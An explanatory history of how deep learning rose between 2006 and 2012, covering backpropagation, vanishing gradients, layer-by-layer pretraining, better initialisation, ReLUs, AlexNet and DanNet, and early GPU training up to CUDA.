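# Why deep learning took off around 2010 and which result came first

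## What changed between 2006 and 2012

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with several layers of adjustable weights. In 2006 few researchers worked on it. By the end of 2012 it was the leading method in speech recognition, and a deep learning system later named AlexNet had just won the main image recognition contest. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a short history from the Computer History Museum in California, Hsu (2025) writes that hardly any leading computer vision papers used neural networks before that win and nearly all did afterwards.

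The central ideas of deep learning were old by 2010. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, dates from 1986 at the latest, and convolutional networks, the type that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, were reading handwritten digits soon after that. The groups behind the best-known results differ on what had been missing. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues concluded in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), and wrote in an epilogue to the 2017 reprint that the "essential missing ingredient" was a large enough set of labelled photographs.

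### How a layered network learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight. In a layered network the bottom layer holds the data (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel) and the top layer gives the answer. The layers in between are "hidden": the task does not specify what their units should do. Each unit j adds up the outputs of the units below it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes the total through a fixed curve f:

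x_j = Σ_i w_ji · y_i, and y_j = f(x_j)

In the 1980s the usual curve was the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is S-shaped and maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. A multilayer perceptron is a network in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next.

Training means finding weights that give the right answers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, measured how wrong a network was by its total error:

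E = ½ Σ_c Σ_j (y_j,c − d_j,c)²

where c runs over the training examples, j over the output units, and d is the desired output. They then changed every weight slightly in the direction that lowers E:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

The learning rate η is a small positive number. The hard part is ∂E/∂w, the effect of one weight on the error, when that weight sits deep inside the network and nobody has said what its unit ought to output. Backpropagation finds it by applying the chain rule of calculus from the top layer down:

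1. For an output unit, ∂E/∂y_j is simply y_j − d_j, the actual output minus the desired one.
2. Multiplying by the slope of the curve gives ∂E/∂x_j, the effect of the unit's total input. For the sigmoid, the slope is y_j(1 − y_j).
3. Multiplying that by y_i, the output of a unit below, gives ∂E/∂w_ji for the connection between the two.
4. For the lower unit itself, ∂E/∂y_i is the sum of ∂E/∂x_j · w_ji over all the units it feeds. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat one layer further down.

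Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 where the answer is 1. The error is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The slope is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and multiplying the error by it gives −0.032. If the unit below had an output of 0.5, the derivative for the connecting weight is −0.032 × 0.5 = −0.016, and with a learning rate η of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.0016. If that weight was 2, the connection passes −0.032 × 2 = −0.064 down to the lower unit.

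Backpropagation mattered because it let hidden units learn to represent useful features. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a five-layer network on facts from two family trees, one English and one Italian, of the form "Colin has an aunt, who is she?" After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, it got the other four right. Some of its hidden units encoded a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family, none of which was explicit in the input. Rumelhart and colleagues credit David Parker and Yann LeCun with independent variants of the procedure, and Hsu describes the 1986 work as a rediscovery.

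### Why many layers were hard to train

Those four steps can be applied to any number of layers, but step 2 can shrink the error signal in a deep network. The sigmoid's slope, y(1 − y), is at most 0.25, when y is 0.5, and is far smaller when y is near 0 or 1. The error signal is multiplied by this slope at each layer on its way down. Ignoring the weights, five layers reduce it to at most 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, of its original size. The weights in the layers nearest the input then barely change from their random starting values, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

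Hochreiter worked out how the weights, as well as the slopes, affect the error signal in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*. He had already described the problem in 1991, in a diploma thesis in Munich. Each layer the signal passes back through multiplies it by a slope and a weight, so with sigmoid units the signal shrinks along any path whose weights are all smaller than 4. Starting weights are usually much smaller than that. In one of their 1986 experiments, Rumelhart and colleagues drew them from between −0.3 and 0.3, and a path through five layers with weights of 0.3 leaves about two millionths of the signal. A unit receives error along many paths, which makes up for some of the loss, but the contributions can differ in sign and cancel.

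Hochreiter rules out two obvious ways to speed up learning in the early layers. Larger weights push the units towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope is close to zero. A higher learning rate enlarges the steps of all layers by the same factor, so the early layers still lag behind the later ones by the same ratio.

His analysis concerns recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in at the next time step. It also applies to layered networks because, as Rumelhart and colleagues had shown, a recurrent network run for three steps is equivalent to a layered network with one layer per step and the same weights in every layer. The effect was easy to produce. On a task that required remembering the first symbol of a sequence, one conventional gradient method succeeded in up to 78% of trials when the gap was four steps, but never when it was ten, even after five million training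 sequences.

The factor of 0.001 was a real handicap, but researchers found more than one way around it. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues worried instead that training might get stuck in a poor solution, but they found that it rarely did. Many researchers later decided that training a deep network from random weights was too difficult. In the prologue to their 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect and say the networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues asked whether deep multilayer perceptrons fail or just need more training time, and finding out could take weeks or months on an ordinary processor. Yilmaz and Poli, in *Successfully and Efficiently Training Deep Multi-layer Perceptrons with Logistic Activation Function*, found that even deep sigmoid networks train well if the starting weights have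 a suitable negative average.

### Convolutional networks and their main rival

One kind of deep network, the convolutional network, had trained fairly well all along. It applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. A filter of 5 by 5 weights fits in 576 positions on an image of 28 by 28 pixels, so 25 weights produce 576 outputs. Connecting each of those outputs to every pixel would take 451,584 weights. The design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in another, and both assumptions are mostly correct for pictures. Most such networks also include pooling layers, which summarise the outputs of neighbouring units so that the exact position of a pattern matters less. LeCun, then a postdoctoral researcher with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, showed in the late 1980s that these networks could learn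 to read handwritten numbers. Running them at scale on high-resolution photographs still took too much computation.

All the training described so far is supervised, meaning that every example comes with the correct answer. People have to supply those answers, and around 2006 most labelled image sets held no more than tens of thousands of pictures. Unsupervised training looks for patterns in unlabelled data, which cost almost nothing to collect. Researchers could combine the two by first setting a network's weights using unlabelled data, a step called unsupervised pretraining, and then training it on labelled data. According to Cireşan and colleagues, the deep networks trained successfully with backpropagation before 2010 either used this step or shared weights as convolutional networks do.

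Most people who worked on images chose by hand what to measure. SIFT, the best known of these hand-designed features, records the directions of the edges in a small patch of the image. A method such as the Fisher vector then combines the patches into one list of numbers for the whole picture. From these lists, a support vector machine learns a boundary between one category and the rest, placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its training has a single best solution, which no one could guarantee for a neural network. But only this last step learned from the labels. Rumelhart and colleagues had made the same complaint about the perceptrons of the 1950s and 1960s, whose feature detectors learned nothing because their connections were fixed by hand.

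### What vision researchers believed

Krizhevsky and colleagues give the fullest account of the prevailing view around 2012 in the prologue they added to the 2017 reprint of their paper. The leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". Most vision researchers thought that a vision system had to be carefully designed by people who understood the task in detail. They assumed that a network could never learn to classify objects in natural photographs just from pictures and the names of the objects in them.

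On this account, the reviewers objected that a network's knowledge lay in weights nobody had chosen, and they would have objected even if its results had been excellent.

Other accounts broadly support the prologue, although it was written by the researchers whose approach won, and they had a reason to stress the resistance they met. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* describes how support vector machines and related methods replaced neural networks after the 1980s, and how the vision community stayed fairly sceptical until AlexNet. Neural networks had always done respectably at recognising handwritten digits, but Cireşan and colleagues write that even there, the trend around 2005 was towards ever more complex support vector machines, or combinations of these with neural networks.

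LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton wrote in a 2015 review that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012. Schmidhuber, in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, calls this misleading, because convolutional networks from his Swiss laboratory had won a prominent traffic-sign contest in 2011. The two statements can both be true, since a method can win contests and still be almost absent from the main vision conferences.

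### Three things dated 2010

Accounts of the period often run together three things that carry the date 2010, and to separate them it helps to know how the ImageNet contest keeps score. The contest, also known by its initials ILSVRC, asks for the right one of 1,000 categories for each photograph. Top-1 error is the share of test images on which a system's first guess is wrong. Top-5 error is the share on which all of its five best guesses are wrong:

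top-5 error = (1/N) Σ_i min_j d(c_ij, C_i)

where N is the number of test images, C_i the correct label of image i, c_ij the system's j-th guess, and d is 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain the five guesses by the labelling. Each photograph has only one label, so a picture of a strawberry and an apple may count as "strawberry", and a system has no way to know which fruit the labellers had in mind. The choice of measure did not affect the rankings, but it changes the numbers a great deal: the winner of 2010 had a top-1 error of 47.1% and a top-5 error of 28.2%.

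That first contest is one of the three things. The winning team used hand-designed features and a support vector machine rather than a deep network. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a 2026 textbook, lists the entry under "pre-deep-learning features".

In March 2010, Cireşan and colleagues reported that a deep network had set a record on a small problem, recognizing handwritten digits. Its error rate was 0.35% on MNIST, a benchmark of small grey images. They trained it using plain backpropagation on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip built for video games that does many simple calculations at once.

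AlexNet dates from 2012, but its paper's main result is a top-5 error of 17.0% on "ILSVRC-2010". Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 contest's images because the organisers had released test labels only for that year. Their winning entry in the 2012 contest scored 15.3%. A reader who sees 17.0% next to 28.2% in a table headed 2010 could easily conclude that a deep network won in 2010. The Gradient also misdates AlexNet's victory, placing it in 2011.

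### Seven candidates for the turning point

Seven results or lines of work have some claim to be the moment when deep learning took off:

- From 2006, several groups set the weights of deep networks layer by layer on unlabelled data and only then trained them on labels.
- Between 2004 and 2009, a few researchers moved neural networks onto GPUs, which became much easier once the chipmaker Nvidia released its programming system CUDA in 2007.
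- In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA set the digit record with ordinary multilayer perceptrons.
- Between 2009 and 2012, deep networks moved to the front in speech and handwriting recognition, and speech is where Hinton's students in Toronto had their first successes with GPUs.
- In 2009, Fei-Fei Li's group completed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs far larger than any before it, and from 2010 the yearly contest let every team train and test on the same part of it.
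- In 2011 and 2012, DanNet, a series of convolutional networks that Cireşan and colleagues trained on GPUs, won four image contests.
- In 2012, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

Comparing the early deep learning results requires five facts about each: the data, the hardware, the training method, the result, and who changed course because of it. Without the last, the comparison would simply favor the earliest result. Hsu dates DanNet's victories before AlexNet's but judges that they could not change the field's direction because they came on smaller data sets. Researchers responded quickly to AlexNet. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest used deep convolutional networks.

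## Layer-by-layer pretraining and the methods that replaced it, 2006–2012

The case for 2006 as the turning point rests on a method of training deep networks one layer at a time, mostly without labels. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) applied it to a network with three hidden layers that recognised handwritten digits. *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006) combined it with backpropagation. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) called these algorithms and their close relatives "the breakthrough to effective training strategies for deep architectures". That judgement came from inside the movement, since Yoshua Bengio had helped to develop one of the related algorithms.

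Layer-by-layer pretraining gets around vanishing gradients by giving each layer its own task, so the layer can learn that task without an error signal from the top of the network.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

The building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM. It has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, which come to detect features. Every visible unit connects to every hidden one, and the connection has the same weight in both directions. Units in the same layer do not connect to each other. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and its total input sets only the probability that it turns on:

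p(h_j = 1) = σ(b_j + Σ_i v_i · w_ij)

p(v_i = 1) = σ(a_i + Σ_j h_j · w_ij)

Here σ is the logistic sigmoid, v_i is a visible unit and h_j is a hidden unit. The biases a_i and b_j determine how likely each unit is to turn on when it receives no input.

An RBM is a statistical model of its data. It assigns a probability to every possible image, and training should raise the probability of the images in the training set. The exact rule for doing so compares two averages:

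∂ log p(v)/∂w_ij = ⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_model

The first average is how often pixel i and feature j are on together when the visible units hold real images. The second is how often they are on together when the machine runs freely, with the two layers updating each other in turn until nothing remains of the starting image. Waiting for that takes far too long. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton had published in 2002, cuts the process short, usually after a single round:

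1. Set the visible units to a training image and draw the hidden units from the first formula.
2. Draw a new set of visible units from the second formula. This is the machine's reconstruction of the image.
3. Update the hidden units once more, this time from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight by Δw_ij = ε(⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_recon), where ε is the learning rate.

Suppose a pixel and a feature are on together for 60% of the training images but only 45% of the reconstructions. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, which makes the pair more likely to turn on together. The rule, which uses no labels, stops changing the weights once the reconstructions have the same statistics as the data.

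### Stacking the machines

A single RBM has only one layer of features. Hinton and Salakhutdinov built a deep classifier for MNIST by stacking three of them:

1. They trained an RBM with 784 visible units, one per pixel, and 500 hidden units on all 60,000 training images, ignoring the labels.
2. They froze its weights and passed every image through it. The 500 hidden-unit probabilities for each image became the data for the next RBM.
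3. They trained a second RBM with 500 hidden units on that data, and a third with 2,000 on the output of the second.
4. They put ten output units on top, one per digit, and trained the whole stack on the labels with backpropagation. The learning rate was low, to avoid disturbing what the pretraining had found.

Hinton and Salakhutdinov reported a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.6% for the best published network trained by backpropagation from random weights.

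Hinton, Osindero and Teh had kept their stack as a "deep belief net", a model that can generate images of digits as well as classify them. They fed the labels into the top RBM along with the features, and fine-tuned the model by alternating upward and downward passes instead of using backpropagation. Layer-by-layer training took a few hours per layer and left an error of 2.49%. Fine-tuning halved the error to 1.25%, and the two stages together took about a week of computing.

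They also gave a mathematical reason why another layer should help. The probability that the model assigns to an image v has a lower bound:

log p(v) ≥ Σ_h Q(h|v) [log p(h) + log p(v|h)] − Σ_h Q(h|v) log Q(h|v)

In this formula, h is a pattern of hidden units, and Q(h|v) is the probability that the first layer produces that pattern from the image. Freezing the first layer fixes everything on the right except log p(h), the log probability of the hidden pattern. A second RBM that models those patterns better therefore raises the bound. The proof assumes exact training, and Hinton and colleagues note that contrastive divergence voids the guarantee. The proof also concerns how well the model accounts for the images, not how well it classifies them.

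The digit results were weak evidence that deep networks had become the better method. The test set has 10,000 images, so an error of 1.25% means 125 mistakes, against 140 for the support vector machine. When Hinton and colleagues left their network running for six more weeks, its error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%. The network with 1.6% error had a single hidden layer of 800 units, so that comparison does not separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of depth. All these figures also come from a version of the task in which the program is not given information about which pixels are neighbours. Hinton and colleagues' table of results includes a convolutional network from 2003 that used this information and extra, distorted images. It was trained by backpropagation alone and had an error of 0.4%.

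### Why pretraining seemed necessary

Hinton and Salakhutdinov had stronger evidence from another kind of network. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. Theirs reduced images of curves from 784 pixels to six numbers through five intermediate layers, then rebuilt the images through a mirror-image set of layers. It improved quickly after pretraining but made no progress when it started from small random weights. A shallow autoencoder, with one layer on either side of the six numbers, could learn from random weights, though much more slowly than with pretraining.

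In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, also from 2006, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues justified the extra layers with the theory of logic circuits, which suggests that a shallow network needs exponentially more units than a deep one for some functions. They also tested whether pretraining helps the lower layers. A large top layer can memorise the training set whatever the layers below it do, so they limited the top layer to 20 units. The pretrained networks still had lower errors than networks without pretraining, on both the training and test images. Training layer by layer with labels also beat ordinary training, so some of the benefit came from building the network up gradually.

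Pretraining improved convolutional networks too, but only slightly. In 2006, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues added 600,000 distorted digits to the training set and got an error of 0.49% with backpropagation alone and 0.39% with pretraining first, according to a lecture slide headed *Unsupervised "pre-training" also helps for models that have more data*. The 0.39% was a record, beating the convolutional network of 2003 by one image in 10,000.

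### What pretraining did

Erhan and colleagues ran the most thorough tests, training networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, with and without pretraining, from up to 400 random starts each. With pretraining, the error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four. Without it, the error rose after two layers, results varied more between starts as layers were added, and networks with five hidden layers failed to train. For two hidden layers, the average error was 1.37% with pretraining and 1.77% without.

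They then tried to separate three explanations for why pretraining helped. The simplest was that it gives the weights a better overall scale. To test this, they replaced each layer's pretrained weights with random ones that had the same spread of values, then trained the network. The error with two layers was 1.69%, so most of the benefit came from the particular combination of weights.

Another possibility was that pretraining makes optimisation easier, as Bengio and colleagues had concluded, in which case pretrained networks should fit the training set better. The last explanation was regularisation, meaning that pretraining keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training set. Pretrained networks might then fit the training images less well but do better on new ones. Erhan and colleagues found roughly this with two or three hidden layers, where pretrained networks had a lower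 test error at the same training error. Pretraining also harmed networks with very small layers, as an extra constraint would. When they repeated the 2006 experiment with 20 top units and let training run to the end, the pretrained networks had the higher training error, the reverse of the original result.

A normal regulariser helps less as data become plentiful, but pretraining still helped over millions of artificially distorted digits, where it also lowered the training error. Erhan and colleagues suggested that early training commits a network to one region of possible solutions, which it then cannot leave, and that pretraining picks a good region. They acknowledged that other data might lead to different conclusions.

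Their comparison also depended on how they trained the networks that had no pretraining. They drew the starting weights from the range −1/√k to 1/√k, where k is the number of connections a unit receives from the layer below. This was common practice, but in the same year a member of the same Montreal department showed that it was a poor choice.

### Better starting weights

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) studied what goes wrong when deep networks are trained without pretraining. With sigmoid units, the outputs of the top hidden layer soon dropped to almost zero, where the sigmoid curve is flat. A network with four hidden layers eventually recovered, but one with five never did. Deep sigmoid networks that started from pretrained weights did not have this problem.

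Part of the remedy was to use a curve centred on zero, such as the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 in the middle. The rest was a calculation about starting weights. A unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight. If the weights are independent and average zero, the variance of the total is n · Var(w) times that of the inputs. The signal therefore keeps its size from layer to layer only if n · Var(w) = 1. The same holds for the error signal on its way down, except that n is now the number of units in the layer above. Both conditions cannot hold when the layers differ in size, so Glorot and Bengio took a compromise:

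Var(w) = 2 / (n_below + n_above)

Weights drawn uniformly from between −a and a have a variance of a²/3. The usual choice of a = 1/√n makes n · Var(w) equal to 1/3, so the variance of the error signal falls to a third at every layer and to 1/243 of its original value after five. The new rule sets a = √6/√(n_below + n_above), which widens the range from ±0.032 to ±0.055 for layers of 1,000 units.

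This small change was enough to stop the error signal from shrinking as it passed down through the layers at the start of training. The calculation treats the units as linear, which is only roughly true. In practice, the average ratio of a layer's variance to that of the layer below was about 0.8 with the new initial weights and 0.5 with the old ones. Fleuret reproduces one of their accuracy comparisons in the lecture slides *Parameter initialization*. On 100,000 images of overlapping shapes, a network of depth five with the new weights had an error of 50.47%, against 59.47% for a support vector machine. This shows a deep network beating the main rival method without pretraining, but it does not isolate the effect of the weights.

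### Rectified linear units

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces the sigmoid's S-shaped curve with max(0, x). Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so active units, unlike sigmoid units, do not themselves shrink the error signal.

ReLUs came into Hinton's group through pretraining. An RBM's hidden units can only be on or off, so they can't represent how strong a feature is. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) imagined replacing each unit with infinitely many copies that share its weights but are progressively harder to turn on. More copies turn on as the input x grows, and the expected number turned on is very close to log(1 + e^x). Adding random noise to max(0, x) gives an approximation that takes little computation. Jarrett and colleagues had already tried max(0, x) in convolutional networks in 2009 and found that it improved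 recognition, and Nair and Hinton did not claim to be the first to use it.

Nair and Hinton tested the new units on NORB, a set of photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds, with about 290,000 images for training and 58,320 for testing. The test errors were:

| Hidden layers | Pretraining | Binary units | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 23.0% | 17.8% |
| One | Yes | 18.7% | 16.5% |
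| Two | No | 23.6% | 17.6% |
| Two | Both layers | 18.8% | 15.2% |

At both depths, ReLU networks without pretraining had lower error than pretrained networks of binary units. Pretraining still helped the ReLU networks, but with two layers it lowered their error by 2.4 percentage points, half the reduction it gave binary units. Convolutional networks did far better than any of these, with errors of 7.2% or less, although they used sharper images.

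In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) found that deep ReLU networks could reach their best performance without any pretraining when the task had a large labelled data set. Extra unlabelled data could still help in other cases. *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* (2013) describes the same change in speech recognition, where very deep ReLU networks trained from random weights made fewer word errors than sigmoid networks of the same design.

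### A better optimiser

James Martens, at the University of Toronto, kept the old units but changed the method for updating the weights. His paper *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (2010) uses curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes as a weight changes. In the simplest case, a second-order method like this one divides the slope by the curvature to get the step size. A slope of 0.001 would normally mean a tiny step, but if the curvature is also 0.001, the step is 1. The method can therefore make large changes to weights in the early layers while making small changes to others.

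A full table of curvatures for a million weights has a trillion entries, too many to be practical. Martens's method avoids building the table by computing only its product with one direction at a time. He applied it to the deep autoencoders of Hinton and Salakhutdinov, the strongest example of a network that needed pretraining. He trained them from random weights and reported better results than theirs on the same tasks.

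### Google's cat experiment

While these methods removed the need for pretraining, other researchers were testing what unlabelled data could do on a much larger scale. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, estimated that several well-known deep belief nets had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. They moved the training to GPUs so that they could train larger networks. Ng then worked with a team at Google that used a very large number of ordinary processors instead.

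*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) described a network with nine layers and 1 billion connections. It was trained for three days on 1,000 machines, with 16,000 processor cores in total, using 10 million unlabelled images of 200 by 200 pixels, each a frame from a different YouTube video. The network was an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its input while keeping few of its features active. Each unit took input from only a small patch of the layer below, but unlike in a convolutional network, every position had its own weights. The team trained all the layers together, so by 2012 even the largest unsupervised experiment no longer used layer-by-layer training.

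Le and colleagues then looked for single units that responded to particular objects. The best unit for faces distinguished them from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. The team did use labels at this stage, picking the unit and setting its threshold with the labelled test images. But the unit had learned from faces during training, since the best score fell to 72.5% when the team removed images containing faces from the training set and trained again. Other units responded to human bodies and cat faces.

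The experiment became famous for identifying cats. In June 2012 *The New York Times* reported it under the headline "How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000".

The team also trained the network further on labelled photographs from ImageNet. The network then identified 15.8% of images correctly among some 20,000 categories, where random guessing would be right about once in 20,000 tries. This was a relative improvement of 70% on the previous best, which implies an earlier figure of about 9%. The result is not comparable with those from the ImageNet contest, which has only 1,000 categories. It also does not show how much the unlabelled images contributed, since the network was also far larger than its predecessors.

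### The winners of 2011 and 2012

Pretraining brought researchers back to deep networks, including some who later trained them without it. In 2010 Krizhevsky pretrained a convolutional network on 1.6 million unlabelled images before training it with labels. Two years later he, Sutskever and Hinton left pretraining out of AlexNet to simplify their experiments, although they wrote that they expected it would have helped. Cireşan and colleagues had already set their 2010 digit-recognition record without pretraining, and they also left it out of the DanNet networks that won image contests in 2011 and 2012.

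There is therefore a strong case that the 2006 papers revived the field, but a weak one that they supplied the method that won over computer vision researchers. When labelled data was plentiful, better starting weights, ReLUs or longer training gave the same benefit and were easier to use. Pretraining on unlabelled data returned years later in language models, which learn to predict missing or upcoming words in huge amounts of text before any training on labelled examples.

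## The first neural networks on GPUs, 2004–2009

Deep networks that started from random weights usually needed longer training than pretrained ones, and GPUs made long training feasible. Researchers first trained a network on a GPU around 2005, by expressing the calculation as graphics operations. Training on GPUs became practical only after Nvidia released CUDA in 2007.

### Why a GPU suits a neural network

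Nearly all the work in a neural network is multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. A layer of 1,000 units connected to an image of 784 pixels needs 784,000 multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so a chip can do as many at once as it has circuits for.

Handling many images together turns this work into matrix multiplication. Let each row of a matrix W hold the weights of one unit, each column of Y the inputs from one image, and each column of D the error signals of the layer's units for that image. Backpropagation then needs three products per layer:

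- W·Y gives every unit's total input for every image.
- D·Yᵀ gives the effect of every weight on the error, added up over the images.
- Wᵀ·D passes the error signal down to the layer below.

Matrix products take up most of the running time. *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (Warden, 2015) reproduces measurements of a network like AlexNet, in which the layers that reduce to matrix products took 95% of the time on a GPU and 89% on a CPU.

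An ordinary processor has a few fast cores and uses much of its area for control circuits and cache, a small, fast memory. A GPU uses more of its area for arithmetic, because drawing a game scene means repeating the same short calculation for every pixel. The gaming card that Raina and colleagues used in 2009 had 240 small cores, while the computer's main processor had two.

### Programs disguised as graphics

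Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a graphics card, an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, to run a multilayer perceptron that they had already trained. The network classified image patches of 11 by 11 pixels as text or non-text. The card could only draw, so Oh and Jung stored the weights and patches as textures, the pictures that a game wraps around its objects, and drew a rectangle over the whole screen. The card ran a short program called a pixel shader to compute the colour of each pixel, and here each "colour" was one entry in the product of the weight and patch matrices.

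They reported a 20-fold speed-up over the CPU alone. Creating the textures took almost nine-tenths of the GPU's time, and the arithmetic took very little. They did not say how well they had optimized the CPU program, and they did no training on the GPU.

A year later, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard moved from running networks to training them. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, they used backpropagation to train a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. Simard's group at Microsoft worked on handwriting recognition, where training could take more than three weeks. They ruled out several other methods for the GPU, including support vector machines and decision trees, because those methods read from memory too often. GPUs therefore suited neural networks better than support vector machines, their main rival, several years before most researchers came to prefer neural networks.

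The connection between the processor and the graphics card was slow, carrying about a gigabyte per second to the card and far less back. Steinkraus and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the card and sent the images in groups of 1,000. Training a network with N hidden units takes about 3N multiplications for every number sent, so a small network leaves the card waiting for data. They estimated that a network needed at least about 300 hidden units to avoid this.

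Low precision was a second problem. ATI's Radeon X800 stored each number in 24 bits, 16 of them for the digits. A weight near 1 could change only in steps of about 0.000015, so an update of 0.000005 would disappear, even if training repeated it thousands of times. Networks trained on that card had about twice the error rate of those trained on the processor. Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra used 32 bits and matched the processor's accuracy.

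The third difficulty was that the network's calculations had to be written as graphics operations. A pixel shader could write only to its own pixel and could not read its neighbours' results, so adding up a row of numbers was awkward. One training step required about twenty different shaders, written in something close to assembly language.

### How a speed-up can mislead

Steinkraus and colleagues reported that their GPU program trained more than three times as fast as a processor, a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But they also tested Intel's Math Kernel Library, a set of carefully tuned matrix routines, on the same processor:

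| Hidden units | Basic program, images per second | Speed-up from the library | Speed-up from the Nvidia card | Card compared with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 600 | 165 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

For the largest network, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images takes about 11 minutes with the basic program, 5 minutes with the library and 3.4 minutes on the GPU. The GPU is therefore about 1.5 times as fast as the library. For the smallest network, it is slower than the library.

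The basic program was slow because backpropagation reads the weight matrix in a direction that makes poor use of the processor's cache. Intel's library avoids this by rearranging the matrix in small blocks. Steinkraus and colleagues could not do the same on the GPU because neither manufacturer had published the necessary details, so their figure may understate what the card could do. They expected the gap to widen, since GPUs were improving faster than processors and the latest generation had already doubled their speed.

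Two other early GPU programs for multilayer perceptrons show how much a reported speedup depends on the program used for comparison. According to Gauntt's *Survey of Implementation and Visualization of Neural Networks* (2009), one was 200 times as fast as a CPU program of unknown quality, and the other was only twice as fast as a tuned library.

### Convolution as matrix multiplication

Convolutional networks were harder to fit onto a graphics card. *Training convolutional neural networks on graphics processing units* (Puri, 2007), a patent application filed for Microsoft in August 2005, described how to train one by backpropagation in pixel shaders. The program draws a single triangle covering the whole screen, to leave the card's other stages idle, and flattens every table of numbers into a two-dimensional texture.

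Puri and two colleagues then found a simpler way to organise the calculation. As Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, explain, it turns each convolutional layer into an ordinary matrix product. A filter is so small that the obvious program, a set of short nested loops, runs inefficiently. Their method, called unrolling, copies the data into a more convenient layout first:

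1. Place the filter at one position on the image and copy the pixels under it into a row.
2. Do the same for every other position, and stack the rows into a matrix.
3. Write the filter's weights as a column.
4. Multiply the matrix by the column. Each entry of the result is the filter's output at one position.

*Unrolled Memory Inner Products* (2017) gives the sizes for a small case. A filter of 3 by 3 weights fits in 144 positions on an image of 14 by 14 pixels, so the matrix has 144 rows and 9 columns. With 50 filters, the column of weights becomes a 9 by 50 matrix, and one multiplication gives all 7,200 outputs. This takes more memory, because neighbouring positions overlap and the 196 pixels become 1,296 numbers. The backward pass is also a matrix product, so a programmer with a fast matrix multiplication routine can train a convolutional network almost as easily as a multilayer perceptron.

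Chellapilla, Puri and Simard tested the method on handwritten digits and on a set of 94 printed characters. Unrolling with a tuned library on the CPU made training 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as before, and their GPU program made it 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast. If the ends of the two ranges correspond, the GPU program was only about 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast as the tuned CPU version. Summing numbers was still slow on the GPU. According to a summary by OpenGenus, the program worked best when it combined ten values per pass, so a sum of 1,000 values took three passes.

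### CUDA

Ian Buck, the second author of the 2005 paper, had spent years trying to make such disguises unnecessary. Nvidia's *Inside the Programming Evolution of GPU Computing* dates his interest to 2000, when he was at Stanford and the programs that ran at each pixel had only four to eight instructions. At Stanford he led the development of Brook, a language for general calculation on GPUs. In 3DTested's *Exclusive Interview*, he says that he started CUDA at Nvidia in 2005 with one other engineer. Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 and released it to developers in 2007, according to KubeDojo's *Chapter 42*.

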